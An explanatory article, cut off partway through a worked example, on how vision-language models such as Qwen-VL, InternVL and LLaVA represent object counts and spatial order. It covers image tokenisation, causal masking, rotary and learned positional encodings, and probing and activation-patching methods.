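# How vision-language models track counts and the spatial order of image tokens, and what positional encodings contribute

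## How an image becomes a sequence of tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, report how many birds sit on a wire, or identify which of two cups is on the left. In most current VLMs, a vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors as a sequence together with the words of the question. The sequence has a single order, although an image can be traversed in many different orders. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how a model counts objects from this sequence, whether it keeps a running tally, and which signals it uses to determine where each object was in the image.

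Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, whose internal values anyone can read and edit. They are Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, InternVL from the research group OpenGVLab, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral's Pixtral, and LLaVA, an early academic design. Most of the versions studied have 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger commercial systems.

### Patches, encoder and merger

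The model first cuts the image into square patches, usually 14 pixels on a side, and converts each into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. The vision encoder then processes these vectors. Like the language model that comes after it, the encoder is a transformer.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes three further vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets how much of $j$'s value flows into $i$:

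$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $p_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. This step, called attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens. A small network then processes each token on its own. The layer adds its results to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this accumulated vector the residual stream and usually look there for a count or a location. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, point out that a token's final state is therefore a sum that includes the output of every earlier layer.

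In the encoder, a patch can usually attend to every other patch. Qwen2.5-VL restricts this to save computation. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), 28 of the 32 encoder layers limit attention to windows of at most 8 by 8 patches, and the other four allow attention across the whole image. The last of those four is also the encoder's final layer, so each patch vector can still draw information from anywhere in the image before it leaves the encoder.

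A small connecting network, called the merger or adapter, then converts the patch vectors to the width that the language model expects. In many models it also reduces their number. Qwen2.5-VL joins each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring patch vectors into one token, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemma 3's encoder as taking images of 896 by 896 pixels in 14-pixel patches, which makes 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of tokens after pooling as 256, or one for every sixteen patches. LLaVA-1.5 does not merge patches, so its 576 patches become 576 tokens.

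Merging can put two small birds in a single token, while one large bird can spread over dozens. Counting the tokens that encode "bird" would give too low a count in the first case and too high a count in the second, so a mechanism that counts along the tokens has to identify which ones belong to the same object.

From here on, the image vectors sit in the language model's input like the vectors of ordinary words, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL. In Qwen3-VL, encoder features enter the language model more than once. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism named DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens' states in the first three language-model layers. This does not lengthen the token sequence.

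### Row by row

The image tokens enter the language model row by row, normally from the top row down and from left to right within each row. In an example grid of 4 by 4 tokens, with rows and columns numbered from 0, three objects each fill exactly one cell. A is in row 0, column 3; B is in row 1, column 0; and C is in row 2, column 2. The token in row $r$ and column $c$ gets the index $4r + c$.

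| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (A) |
| Row 1 | 4 (B) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 (C) | 11 |
| Row 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

The objects appear in the order A, B, C, at indices 3, 4 and 10. A and B are neighbours in the sequence although they lie at opposite edges of the picture. Cells 0 and 4 touch in the picture but are four places apart in the sequence. In LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, vertical neighbours are 24 places apart. The picture itself does not determine this order. Scanning column by column would give the index $4c + r$, and the objects would appear in the order B, C, A.

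### Four ways for position to get in

The language model has information about the image's layout besides the sequence of tokens. With the sequence alone, it would have to work out from the number 10 that C lies in the third row. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the routes by which the layout of an image can reach the answer.

The earliest is the position code inside the vision encoder. The attention formula above doesn't include locations, so without a position code the encoder would treat a patch nearly the same way wherever it was in the image. Qwen2.5-VL encodes each patch's row and column in every encoder layer by rotating the queries and keys. InternVL3 adds a trained vector for each location once, before the first layer, and Qwen3-VL uses both methods.

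The language model then attaches its own position ids. In Qwen2.5-VL, each image token has three ids, for time, row and column, and all tokens of a still image share the same time id. The released version of InternVL3 numbers text and image tokens consecutively in a single sequence, so A's id is 3 higher than the first image token's.

The third route is the token's actual place in the sequence. In InternVL3, this place and the token's position id are the same number, but an experimenter can change one without changing the other. A token's place determines which tokens it can attend to in the language model. If A comes before B and someone swaps their ids without moving the tokens, B can still attend to A, and A still cannot attend to B. Swapping their places while each token keeps its id reverses this access.

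The last of the four is the content of the patches. The pixels inside a patch can show which way a mug's handle or a face in profile points, regardless of the patch's number. Mirroring a photograph changes this content along with the other three, so a model that changes its answer for a mirrored photograph could be relying on any of them.

### What the causal mask rules out

Language models produce text from left to right, and during training they must not have access to the word they are predicting. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$, which makes the weight $p_{ij}$ zero, whenever token $j$ comes after token $i$. Most VLMs apply the same mask to image tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) calls this an artificial restriction because the parts of an image have no inherent order in time.

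In the example, A's token at seat 3 can attend only to seats 0 to 3, which contain no other object. B's token can attend to A but not to C. Only the tokens from seat 10 on, six of the sixteen, can attend to all three objects. Adding layers does not change this, because at every layer a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the language model itself does the counting, it can reach three only at seat 10 or later, or in the text that follows the image.

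The encoder has already let information spread in all directions, so A's vector may contain a trace of C when it reaches the language model. The number three could in principle be readable from position 0, an empty corner of the image, without violating the causal mask. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) describes a conflict between a VLM's encoder, which builds context from all sides, and its language model, which allows context only from earlier tokens.

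In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) measured how much the early tokens lose. They trained LLaVA-type models twice on the same data, once with the ordinary mask and once with image tokens free to attend to one another. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify what each image token's patch shows (wall, ceiling, bed and so on). With the CLIP encoder, the probe was 14.35 percentage points more accurate on the first patch under free attention, and the gap shrank over the patches after it. Averaged over whole images, the best layer improved by only 0.42 points on the standard overlap score. The difference was larger with the SigLIP encoder, which scored 41.26 under free attention and 35.39 with the ordinary mask. Wu and colleagues conclude that a token needs only a modest number of visible neighbours to get its own content right. The small average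 loss is weak evidence about counting, though, because identifying what a patch shows is a fairly local task, while a total depends on every object in the picture.

Unlike the other models named above, Gemma 3 has a language model that lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions and applies the causal rule everywhere else, as Gu and colleagues explain. Claims about "early" and "late" image tokens therefore need to be tested separately on Gemma 3.

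### A question that comes after the image

The mask also prevents image tokens from attending to a question that follows the image, so the states of the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. This effect holds for Gemma 3 as well.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this in Qwen3-VL-8B with a picture of a living room containing a television and a sleeping cat. They asked what sport was on television in one run and what the cat was doing in another. They then compared the image tokens' states between the runs by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the image first, the similarity was 1.000 at every layer. With the question first, it fell with depth to 0.825 at the last layer. The mask guarantees the 1.000, which mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The 0.825 is an empirical finding,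 though from only one image. Most of the change had little to do with which question was asked, since the shifts caused by the two questions were 92 to 96 percent the same.

Abhinandan and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged over many images. They compared the image tokens' states at layer 18 with those the same image produces without any text. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image and 0.86 when it came before, with the most affected patches dropping to 0.62. The 0.91 is below 1 because a fixed system prompt, a general instruction to the model, preceded the image in both cases. When the image came before both the system prompt and the question, the similarity was exactly 1.

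This limits how image tokens can contribute to counting. If a picture of four dogs and two cats comes before the question, the image tokens' states are the same whether the question is "how many dogs?" or "how many cats?". Any tally in those states must therefore be independent of the question. It might cover all objects together, or there might be separate tallies for different kinds. If the states contain no tally, they hold only the information needed to count, and the model selects and counts the relevant objects later, in the question and answer tokens.

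Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on NaturalBench when the question came before the image, even though that order lets the question shape the image tokens. It got 27.0 percent of groups correct with the question first and 35.1 percent with the image first, where a group counts as correct only if all four answers are right. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the drop to the token that produces the answer, which attends little to a question hundreds of tokens back.

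They also tried to work around the mask by showing the image and the question twice, so that every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Compared with repeating the question alone, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench from 35.0 to 37.4 percent and barely changed Gemma-3-27B's (25.3 and 25.5), which fits the fact that Gemma's image tokens already attend both ways. But on Winoground, a harder test of word order and composition, Gemma gained 6.5 points and Qwen only 2.8, so a second copy evidently helps for some reason besides the mask.

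### Total, running count and ordinal index

Write $o_i = 1$ if the token at seat $i$ contains an object and $o_i = 0$ if it does not. The total in the 4 by 4 example is

$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{15} o_i = 3,$$

and since addition does not care about order, it is 3 for any scan. A running count is the partial sum up to a given seat,

$$R_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} o_i,$$

and it does depend on the scan.

| Object | Seat, row by row | Running count there | Seat, column by column | Running count there |
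|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

An ordinal index is an object's place in some order, such as first, second or third. At the three objects it can equal the running count, which makes the two hard to tell apart. But a running count also has a value at empty seats (it stays at 2 from seat 4 to seat 9), while an ordinal index exists only for objects. An ordinal index may also follow an order other than the scan, such as left to right or the order in which a user mentions things. It also doesn't depend on what the object is. If A and C are apples and B is a pear, a running count of apples goes 1, 1, 2, while the ordinal indices of the three fruits stay 1, 2, 3.

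A model can give the right total without having either of the others, for instance by letting one late token collect evidence from all objects at once. A 3 in the last image token could be either a running count or the total, because the two are equal at the last seat. They differ in the middle of the row. At seat 7, after A and B and before C, a running count would be 2, while a total that the encoder had already worked out would be 3.

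## Positional encodings for image tokens

A running count depends on the order of the tokens, and judging left and right depends on each object's column. The attention formula includes neither, so developers either add a trained vector to each patch or rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL models all use variants of these two methods, and the variants differ widely in how strongly a step across the image affects attention.

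### Learned absolute embeddings

The simpler method gives each place $i$ in the patch grid its own trained vector $e_i$ and adds it to the patch vector $x_i$ before the first encoder layer:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + e_i$$

LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies as CLIP ViT-L/14, has 577 of these vectors, each with 1,024 numbers. According to Li and colleagues, 576 of them belong to the patches in a 24 by 24 grid and one belongs to the class token, which stands for no particular patch. InternVL3's encoder works the same way with a 32 by 32 grid.

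The index $i$ numbers the patches from first to last, so the formula contains no rows or columns. The vectors acquire that structure in training. Li and colleagues projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together, and found distinct rows and columns in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. Training can produce this pattern because the grid never changes size. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, patch 24 (counting from 0) is always the first patch of the second row. A differently shaped grid would need a different table of vectors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen3-VL's encoder interpolates the table to fit images of many sizes.

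The effect on attention follows from multiplying out the score. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, then the first layer's score, leaving out scaling and normalisation, is

$$\tilde{x}_i^\top M \tilde{x}_j = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M x_j + e_i^\top M e_j$$

The last term depends only on the two positions and can take a different value for every pair, even pairs that are equally far apart. The second term lets a token attend more to the top left corner, for example, whatever that corner contains. Because $e_i$ stays in the residual stream, later layers can read a patch's location from its vector.

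### One-dimensional RoPE

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds nothing to the residual stream. It divides the $d$ channels of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point around the origin. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, write the rotation for a token at position $m$ as

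$$R(m) = \bigoplus_{n=0}^{d/2-1} \rho(\theta_n m), \qquad \rho(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ means that each pair gets its own 2 by 2 rotation. The frequency $\theta_n$ is the angle, in radians, by which pair $n$ turns per position. *VideoRoPE* (2025) defines it as $\theta_n = \beta^{-2n/d}$, where the base $\beta$ is a large constant. The first pair therefore turns by one radian per position, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

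The score between tokens $i$ and $j$, again without the scaling factor, becomes

$$s_{ij} = (R(m_i) q_i)^\top (R(m_j) k_j) = q_i^\top R(m_i)^\top R(m_j) k_j = q_i^\top R(m_j - m_i) k_j$$

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it. Turning forward by $\theta_n m_j$ and back by $\theta_n m_i$ leaves a turn of $\theta_n(m_j - m_i)$, so the score depends on the two positions only through their difference. For example, suppose a single pair of coordinates turns 0.1 radians per position, and the query and key both start as $(1, 0)$. At positions 3 and 10, their angles are 0.3 and 1.0, and their dot product is $\cos 0.7 \approx 0.76$. At positions 103 and 110, the angles are 10.3 and 11.0, and the dot product is the same.

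With rotary encoding, the attention score can depend on whether the key comes before or after the query. If $\alpha$ is the angle from the query to the key before any rotation, one pair of dimensions contributes $|q||k|\cos(\alpha + \theta_n \Delta)$ to the score, where $\Delta = m_j - m_i$ is the offset from query to key. When $\alpha = 0$, the contribution is the same one place ahead and one place behind. When $\alpha$ is a quarter turn, the contribution is $-|q||k|\sin(\theta_n \Delta)$, which for small rotations is positive if the key comes before the query and negative if it comes after. A model can therefore learn queries and keys that make it attend to one side.

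The rotation depends only on the offset between the two tokens, but the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ may already carry information about absolute location from earlier layers or the encoder.

### 2D-RoPE

Vision encoders can apply the same idea to a row $r$ and a column $c$. Half of the channels turn with the column and the other half with the row. With the superscripts $X$ and $Y$ for the two halves, the formula given by Li and colleagues amounts to

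$$s_{ij} = (q_i^X)^\top R(c_j - c_i)\, k_j^X + (q_i^Y)^\top R(r_j - r_i)\, k_j^Y$$

Each layer of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder divides 1,280 channels among 16 heads, which compute attention in parallel. Each head has 80 channels, 40 for the column and 40 for the row. Rows and columns are counted in patches before merging, so the encoder's grid is twice as fine in each direction as the grid of image tokens. In the 28 layers that limit attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches, patches that attend to each other are at most seven rows and seven columns apart.

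*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced 2D-RoPE to this series so that the model could process images at any resolution. It replaced an existing encoder's absolute position embeddings with this rotation, which needs no fixed-size table because its formula covers any row and column number.

A drawback of 2D-RoPE is that it does not write a patch's location directly into its vector. According to Li and colleagues, the location can appear only through interactions between the contents of patches. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of location in Qwen2.5-VL by averaging the image-token vectors for each of two objects and subtracting one average from the other. The difference vectors for opposite relations, such as left and right, fell along one line, and left–right differences were perpendicular to front–behind differences. This pattern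 broke down without 2D-RoPE. The encoder's attention evidently turns offsets between patches into content that the language model receives.

### M-RoPE

For the language model, Wang and colleagues designed multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE), which replaces the single position $m$ with three ids, $\mathbf{p} = (t, h, w)$, for time, height (the row) and width (the column). Each channel pair $n$ belongs to one axis $a(n)$ and turns with that axis's id:

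$$R(\mathbf{p}) = \bigoplus_{n=0}^{d/2-1} \rho\!\left(\theta_n\, p_{a(n)}\right), \qquad s_{ij} = q_i^\top R(\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i)\, k_j$$

Two tokens of the same still image have the offset $(0,\ h_j - h_i,\ w_j - w_i)$. A text token has the same value in all three position ids, so M-RoPE is identical to one-dimensional RoPE between text tokens. This matters for models that start from a language model trained only on text.

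Each stretch of text or image starts its numbering one above the highest id used so far. Suppose three words precede the 4 by 4 example image, leaving aside the marker tokens at the image's edges. The words have ids 0, 1 and 2. Every image token has the time id 3, and the row and column ids both run from 3 to 6. Object A in row 0, column 3 gets $(3, 3, 6)$, B gets $(3, 4, 3)$ and C gets $(3, 5, 5)$. The first word after the image gets $(7, 7, 7)$, whereas one-dimensional numbering would give it 19. Wang and colleagues consider these smaller ids an advantage for long inputs.

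The shared numbering also gives words a position relative to the picture. The word at 7 is four rows and one column away from A, but two rows and two columns away from C, so their locations alone can change how strongly a question word attends to them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that no choice of ids can remove this effect and keep the layout of the image. Write $R_{xa}$ for the rotation that the ids produce between a word $x$ and a patch $a$, and likewise for other pairs of tokens. The rotation between two patches $a$ and $b$ is then fixed by their rotations towards the word:

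$$R_{ab} = R_{xa}^{-1}\, R_{xb}$$

If the word has the same rotation towards every patch, the right-hand side is a rotation multiplied by its own inverse, which is no rotation. The patches therefore have no positional relation to each other. To separate the two effects, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had to use one set of ids for attention between words and patches and another for attention among patches. In their experiments, the first set contributed little and the second helped models locate fine details.

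### How far each axis turns

M-RoPE uses different frequencies for its three position ids. According to *VideoRoPE*, Qwen2-VL assigns the first 32 of the 128 channels in a head to time, the next 48 to one spatial axis and the last 48 to the other. Since frequencies fall with $n$, time gets the fastest pairs and the last group gets the slowest. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* gives the same head size of 128, and Cui and colleagues put the fastest width pair in that model at 0.000178 radians per position. The last group begins at pair 40, so $\beta^{-80/128} = 0.000178$. This implies a base of about one million, from which the other frequencies can be calculated.

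| Axis | Pairs | Fastest pair (radians per position) | Slowest pair (radians per position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Height (row) | 24 | 0.032 | 0.00022 |
| Width (column) | 24 | 0.000178 | 0.0000012 |

Within a still image, the time offset between tokens is zero, so the fast pairs, which encode time, contribute no positional difference. Pairs in the middle of the frequency range encode rows. Slow pairs encode columns, and even the fastest of these completes a full turn only over about 35,000 columns.

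Cui and colleagues mirrored the width ids of the image tokens to test whether the language model uses them. In an image 36 tokens wide, the token in column 0 gets the id of column 35 and the reverse, a move of 35 positions. The largest change in any token's angle is

$$35 \times 0.000178 \approx 0.0062 \text{ radians},$$

or about a third of a degree. Between two tokens at opposite ends of a row, the offset changes from 35 to −35, which doubles the figure to about 0.012 radians. Even then the contribution of a width pair to the score changes by at most 1.2 percent of $|q||k|$ for that pair. An answer that survives this edit is weak evidence that the language model ignores columns, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

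The same edit changes the rotations far more in InternVL3-2B, whose language model gives each token a single position id and applies all frequencies to it. An image of one 448 by 448 tile gives 16 by 16 tokens, so mirroring the ids within each row moves them by up to 15 positions. Over that distance the fastest pair turns by 15 radians, which is two full turns and another 2.4 radians. Cui and colleagues measured each change as the smallest angle between the original and new rotations, which is at most half a turn, and found an average of 0.32 radians over all channels and tokens. That average is about fifty times the maximum change in Qwen2.5-VL's width channels.

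Published descriptions disagree about which spatial axis has the slow channels. *VideoRoPE* labels the last group vertical, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes $h$ as horizontal and $w$ as vertical. The reports on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL list the components as temporal, height and width. Cui and colleagues, who edited the ids in the released models, also place width last. On balance, the evidence favours the table above. If the labels were reversed, the language model's weak axis would be up–down instead of left–right.

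### Interleaved frequencies

Qwen3-VL changes this allocation. Its developers write that separate blocks of frequencies for time, height and width lead to an unbalanced spectrum and worse results on long videos. A likely reason is that the slowest time pair in the table repeats after about 160 positions, so no single time pair can put two distant moments in order. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a sibling model that also processes sound, similarly states that the old design captures fine local changes in time but can hinder a model on longer sequences.

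*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) describes a remedy that assigns frequency indices to the axes cyclically, so that time, height and width each receive fast, medium and slow pairs. Qwen3-Omni interleaves 24 pairs for time with 20 for height and 20 for width. Text tokens still have three equal ids, so the scheme still reduces to ordinary RoPE for them.

The change was meant for video but also affects still images. If the order is time, height, width and the base is one million, the fastest width pair would be the third of the 64 and would rotate by 0.65 radians per column, over 3,600 times as far as the fastest width pair in Qwen2.5-VL. Editing the width ids in Qwen3-VL is therefore a more demanding test of whether the language model uses them.

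### Variable increments for image tokens

InternVL3 keeps one id per token but was trained with steps of varying size. The method, variable visual position encoding (V2PE), comes from Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *V2PE*. They argue that neighbouring image tokens resemble each other more than neighbouring words do, and that large numbers of image tokens push the ids beyond the range on which the model was trained. Their rule is

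$$p_i = p_{i-1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is text} \\ \delta & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to an image} \end{cases}$$

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirm in *InternVL3* that they adopted this method. During training, they drew $\delta$ at random for each image from the nine values 1, 1/2, 1/4, down to 1/256, and kept it constant within the image. At 1/256, the 256 tokens of a tile together take up a single position. A smaller $\delta$ preserves scan order and the ratios between distances but shrinks every rotation within the image by the same factor. Moving down one row in a tile 16 tokens wide advances the position by $16\delta$, which ranges from 16 positions to one sixteenth of a position.

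Ge and colleagues tested V2PE on an earlier model, InternVL2-2B, after further training on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. The test consisted of questions about long mixtures of text and images. At 16,000 tokens, step size made little difference, with scores between 58.2 and 63.4. At 64,000 tokens, the model scored 25.9 with a step of 1, 42.5 with a step of 1/16, and 40.3 with the smallest step, 1/256. These results support using V2PE to fit long inputs into the trained range, but they do not show that smaller steps help a model place objects within one picture.

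A user of InternVL3 can choose $\delta$ when running the model. The released code numbers image tokens consecutively, which is a step of 1, and Cui and colleagues' figure of 0.32 radians is for that setting. They also suggest that training with varied steps may have made the language model less sensitive to the ids of image tokens, since the same distance in the picture corresponded to nine different sets of angles.

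### Which model uses which scheme

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Learned absolute embedding | One-dimensional RoPE |
| Qwen2-VL | 2D-RoPE | M-RoPE, one block of frequencies per axis |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2D-RoPE | M-RoPE, one block of frequencies per axis; time ids follow clock time in video |
| Qwen3-VL | 2D-RoPE and interpolated absolute embedding | M-RoPE, interleaved frequencies |
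| InternVL3 | Learned absolute embedding | One-dimensional RoPE, trained with V2PE |

Both entries for the three Qwen models come from the developers' reports. For InternVL3, Zhu and colleagues describe the ids in the language model, and Cui and colleagues identify the encoder's embedding. The support for LLaVA-1.5's language model is less direct. Cui and colleagues list an experiment in which another group applied an extra RoPE rotation to the keys of the model's image tokens.

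InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5 use learned position embeddings in the vision encoder and one-dimensional position ids in the language model, while Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use rotary encodings in both. Comparing the two groups therefore can't isolate the effect of either component's encoding, because both encodings differ, as do the training data and other factors. Editing one positional encoding inside a trained model avoids this problem.

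### Two neighbours in a column

The schemes differ most clearly on patches that touch vertically. The offsets below run from the first cell to the second in three pairs of cells from the 4 by 4 grid, including cells 3 and 4, which contain objects A and B.

| Pair | One-dimensional RoPE | V2PE with $\delta = 1/4$ | 2D-RoPE (row, column) | M-RoPE (time, row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, side by side | 1 | 1/4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
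| 0 and 4, one above the other | 4 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 and 4, opposite edges | 1 | 1/4 | (1, −3) | (0, 1, −3) |

In 2D-RoPE, vertical neighbours are one step apart, just like horizontal ones. In one-dimensional RoPE, vertical neighbours are a whole row apart, while the last cell of one row and the first cell of the next have the same relative rotation as two horizontally adjacent cells. In LLaVA's 24-wide grid, 23 of the 575 pairs of consecutive tokens cross rows in this way. An offset of 23 is also ambiguous, because it leads from column 0 to the far end of the same row, but from any other column to the neighbour below and to the left.

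A language model with one-dimensional position ids can still learn that "24 places later" means "directly below", as long as every image has 24 columns. If the model accepts images of any shape, the grid width varies and no single offset always means "directly below". M-RoPE avoids this problem because the offset for the cell below is $(0, 1, 0)$ at every width.

Moving one row down or one column across changes an image token's position ids by the same amount, but the two steps can affect attention very differently. In Qwen2.5-VL's language model, one row down rotates the fastest height pair by 0.032 radians, while one column across rotates the fastest width pair by 0.000178 radians, smaller by a factor of 178, so the horizontal step barely changes the attention scores.

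A running count depends on scan order, which is easier to recover from one-dimensional ids than from M-RoPE ids. With one-dimensional ids, the later of two image tokens always has the higher number. With M-RoPE, B comes after A in the sequence but has a lower width id, so recovering the order from the ids requires comparing rows first and then columns within a row. The causal mask supplies the order without this comparison.

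## What probes and interventions can show about count and order

Suppose a VLM answers "5" for a photograph of five birds. The number five is present in one of the model's internal vectors if a simple classifier can recover it from there. It is necessary if the model no longer answers "5" once a researcher removes it. It is sufficient if copying the vector into a run on a photograph of three birds makes the model answer "5". A number can be present without the model using it, and it can be sufficient without being necessary if the model holds a second copy.

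### Linear probes

Linear probes test for presence. A researcher runs the model on many images, saves the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen token and layer, and labels each vector with the property of interest. The researcher then trains a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and an offset $\mathbf{b}$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

predicts the label, and checks the predictions on new images. The model itself stays as it was. High accuracy shows that weighted sums of the vector's components are enough to recover the property. It does not show that any later layer computes those sums.

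In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Cui and colleagues cited so far) trained a probe to tell which of three objects in a row a token belongs to. In Qwen2-VL-7B each object covered 2 by 2 tokens, so 90 training images gave 1,080 vectors. The probe was nearly perfect on 30 further images. Its accuracy on the training images is uninformative, because each vector has thousands of components, and a linear probe with more components than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

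A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The researcher gives each kind of object a fixed random label, such as "2" for every red square and "1" for every blue one, and trains the same probe on these labels. If the probe predicts the random labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that the model encodes the property. Another precaution is to give the probe fewer components. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, compressed the vectors of Qwen3-VL-32B to 32 components before probing them.

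Pang and colleagues used pictures of Go boards and asked for the number of black stones. Their probe decides for each token $z_i$ whether it contains a black stone, and they add up the decisions:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

The researchers call $N_H$ the hidden number. In a small model they trained, it matched the true number of stones on boards with up to 120, although the probe was trained on boards with at most 49. But the researchers' code does the addition, so the result shows only that the probe can identify each stone. It would be the same in a model that didn't represent the total. Each stone also fills exactly one patch, so a linear classifier could probably pick out the black stones from the raw pixels.

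### Removing activations

Zero patching tests whether a model needs particular activations by setting them to zero and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with synthetic pictures of simple shapes. Zeroing the image tokens lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.65 on average, and zeroing the question lowered it by 0.05. The model evidently needs the image tokens to count, but any model would, whether or not those tokens hold a tally, because zeroing them also removes the information about the objects.

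Removing one object's token is more informative, but replacing it with a vector of zeros gives the later layers an input they never receive in normal use, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to counting. Mean patching reduces this problem by inserting the average activation over many inputs, which removes what is specific to one image and keeps the values in a more typical range.

When Pang and colleagues masked between one and five tokens that their probe had identified as black stones, the small model's answer fell by exactly the number of masked tokens. This shows that each of those tokens adds one to the count, and an error of such a predictable size is better evidence than a collapse in performance would be. It remains open whether the model adds the tokens up along the way or all at once at the end.

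If a model has two sources of the same information, it may still answer correctly after researchers remove one, and they might wrongly conclude that the model did not use it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the order of three coloured squares from the encoder's output. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and took the background vectors from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Further tests showed that the language model was now producing order information of its own.

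### Interchange patching

Interchange patching replaces an activation with the one that the same model produces for another input. The researcher runs the model on an input $x$ and a counterfactual input $x'$, then runs it on $x$ again with the activation at layer $\ell$ taken from $x'$:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{int}} = f\big(x;\ \mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell(x')\big)$$

If $x$ shows three birds and $x'$ shows five, an answer of "5" is evidence that the patched activation encodes the number, or at least information that later layers use to compute it.

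How much patching reveals depends on how much the researcher replaces. When the question follows the image, replacing every image token at every layer gives the question exactly the input it would have received from the second photograph, so the answer must follow the second photograph, whatever the mechanism. If the researcher patches only one object's token at one layer, the answer could stay at "3", so a change to "5" locates information that affects the count.

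Cui and colleagues explain that the direction of the copy also matters. Suppose one photograph shows five birds and a second is the same photograph with the birds painted out. Copying an activation from the model's run on the second photograph into its run on the first tests whether that activation is necessary for "5", and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

A good counterfactual produces a different answer under each hypothesis. Cui, Prakash and colleagues used two images of coloured squares. In the first, a red square is on the left and a blue one is third, and the correct answer to the question is "red". The second has other colours, and the correct answer is "black", the colour of its third square. They copied the state of the last prompt token from the second run into the first. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays red. If the copied state contains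 the colour itself, the answer becomes black. If it contains only the position "third", the model looks up the third square of the first image and answers blue. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer was red when they patched early layers, blue when they patched later ones and black when they patched the last ones, so the model had selected a position before it retrieved the colour.

### Scoring an intervention

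Hasani and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a causal influence score. Let $C'$ be the input that receives the patch and $C^*$ the same input after patching. Let $r'$ be the model's original answer for $C'$, and $\tilde{r}$ the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch. The score is half the sum of what $\tilde{r}$ gains and what $r'$ loses:

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P(\tilde{r}\mid C^*) - P(\tilde{r}\mid C')\big) + \big(P(r'\mid C') - P(r'\mid C^*)\big)\Big]$$

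The following probabilities are invented. The image shows three birds, and the patch should change the answer to "5".

| | P("5") | P("3") |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.05 | 0.80 |
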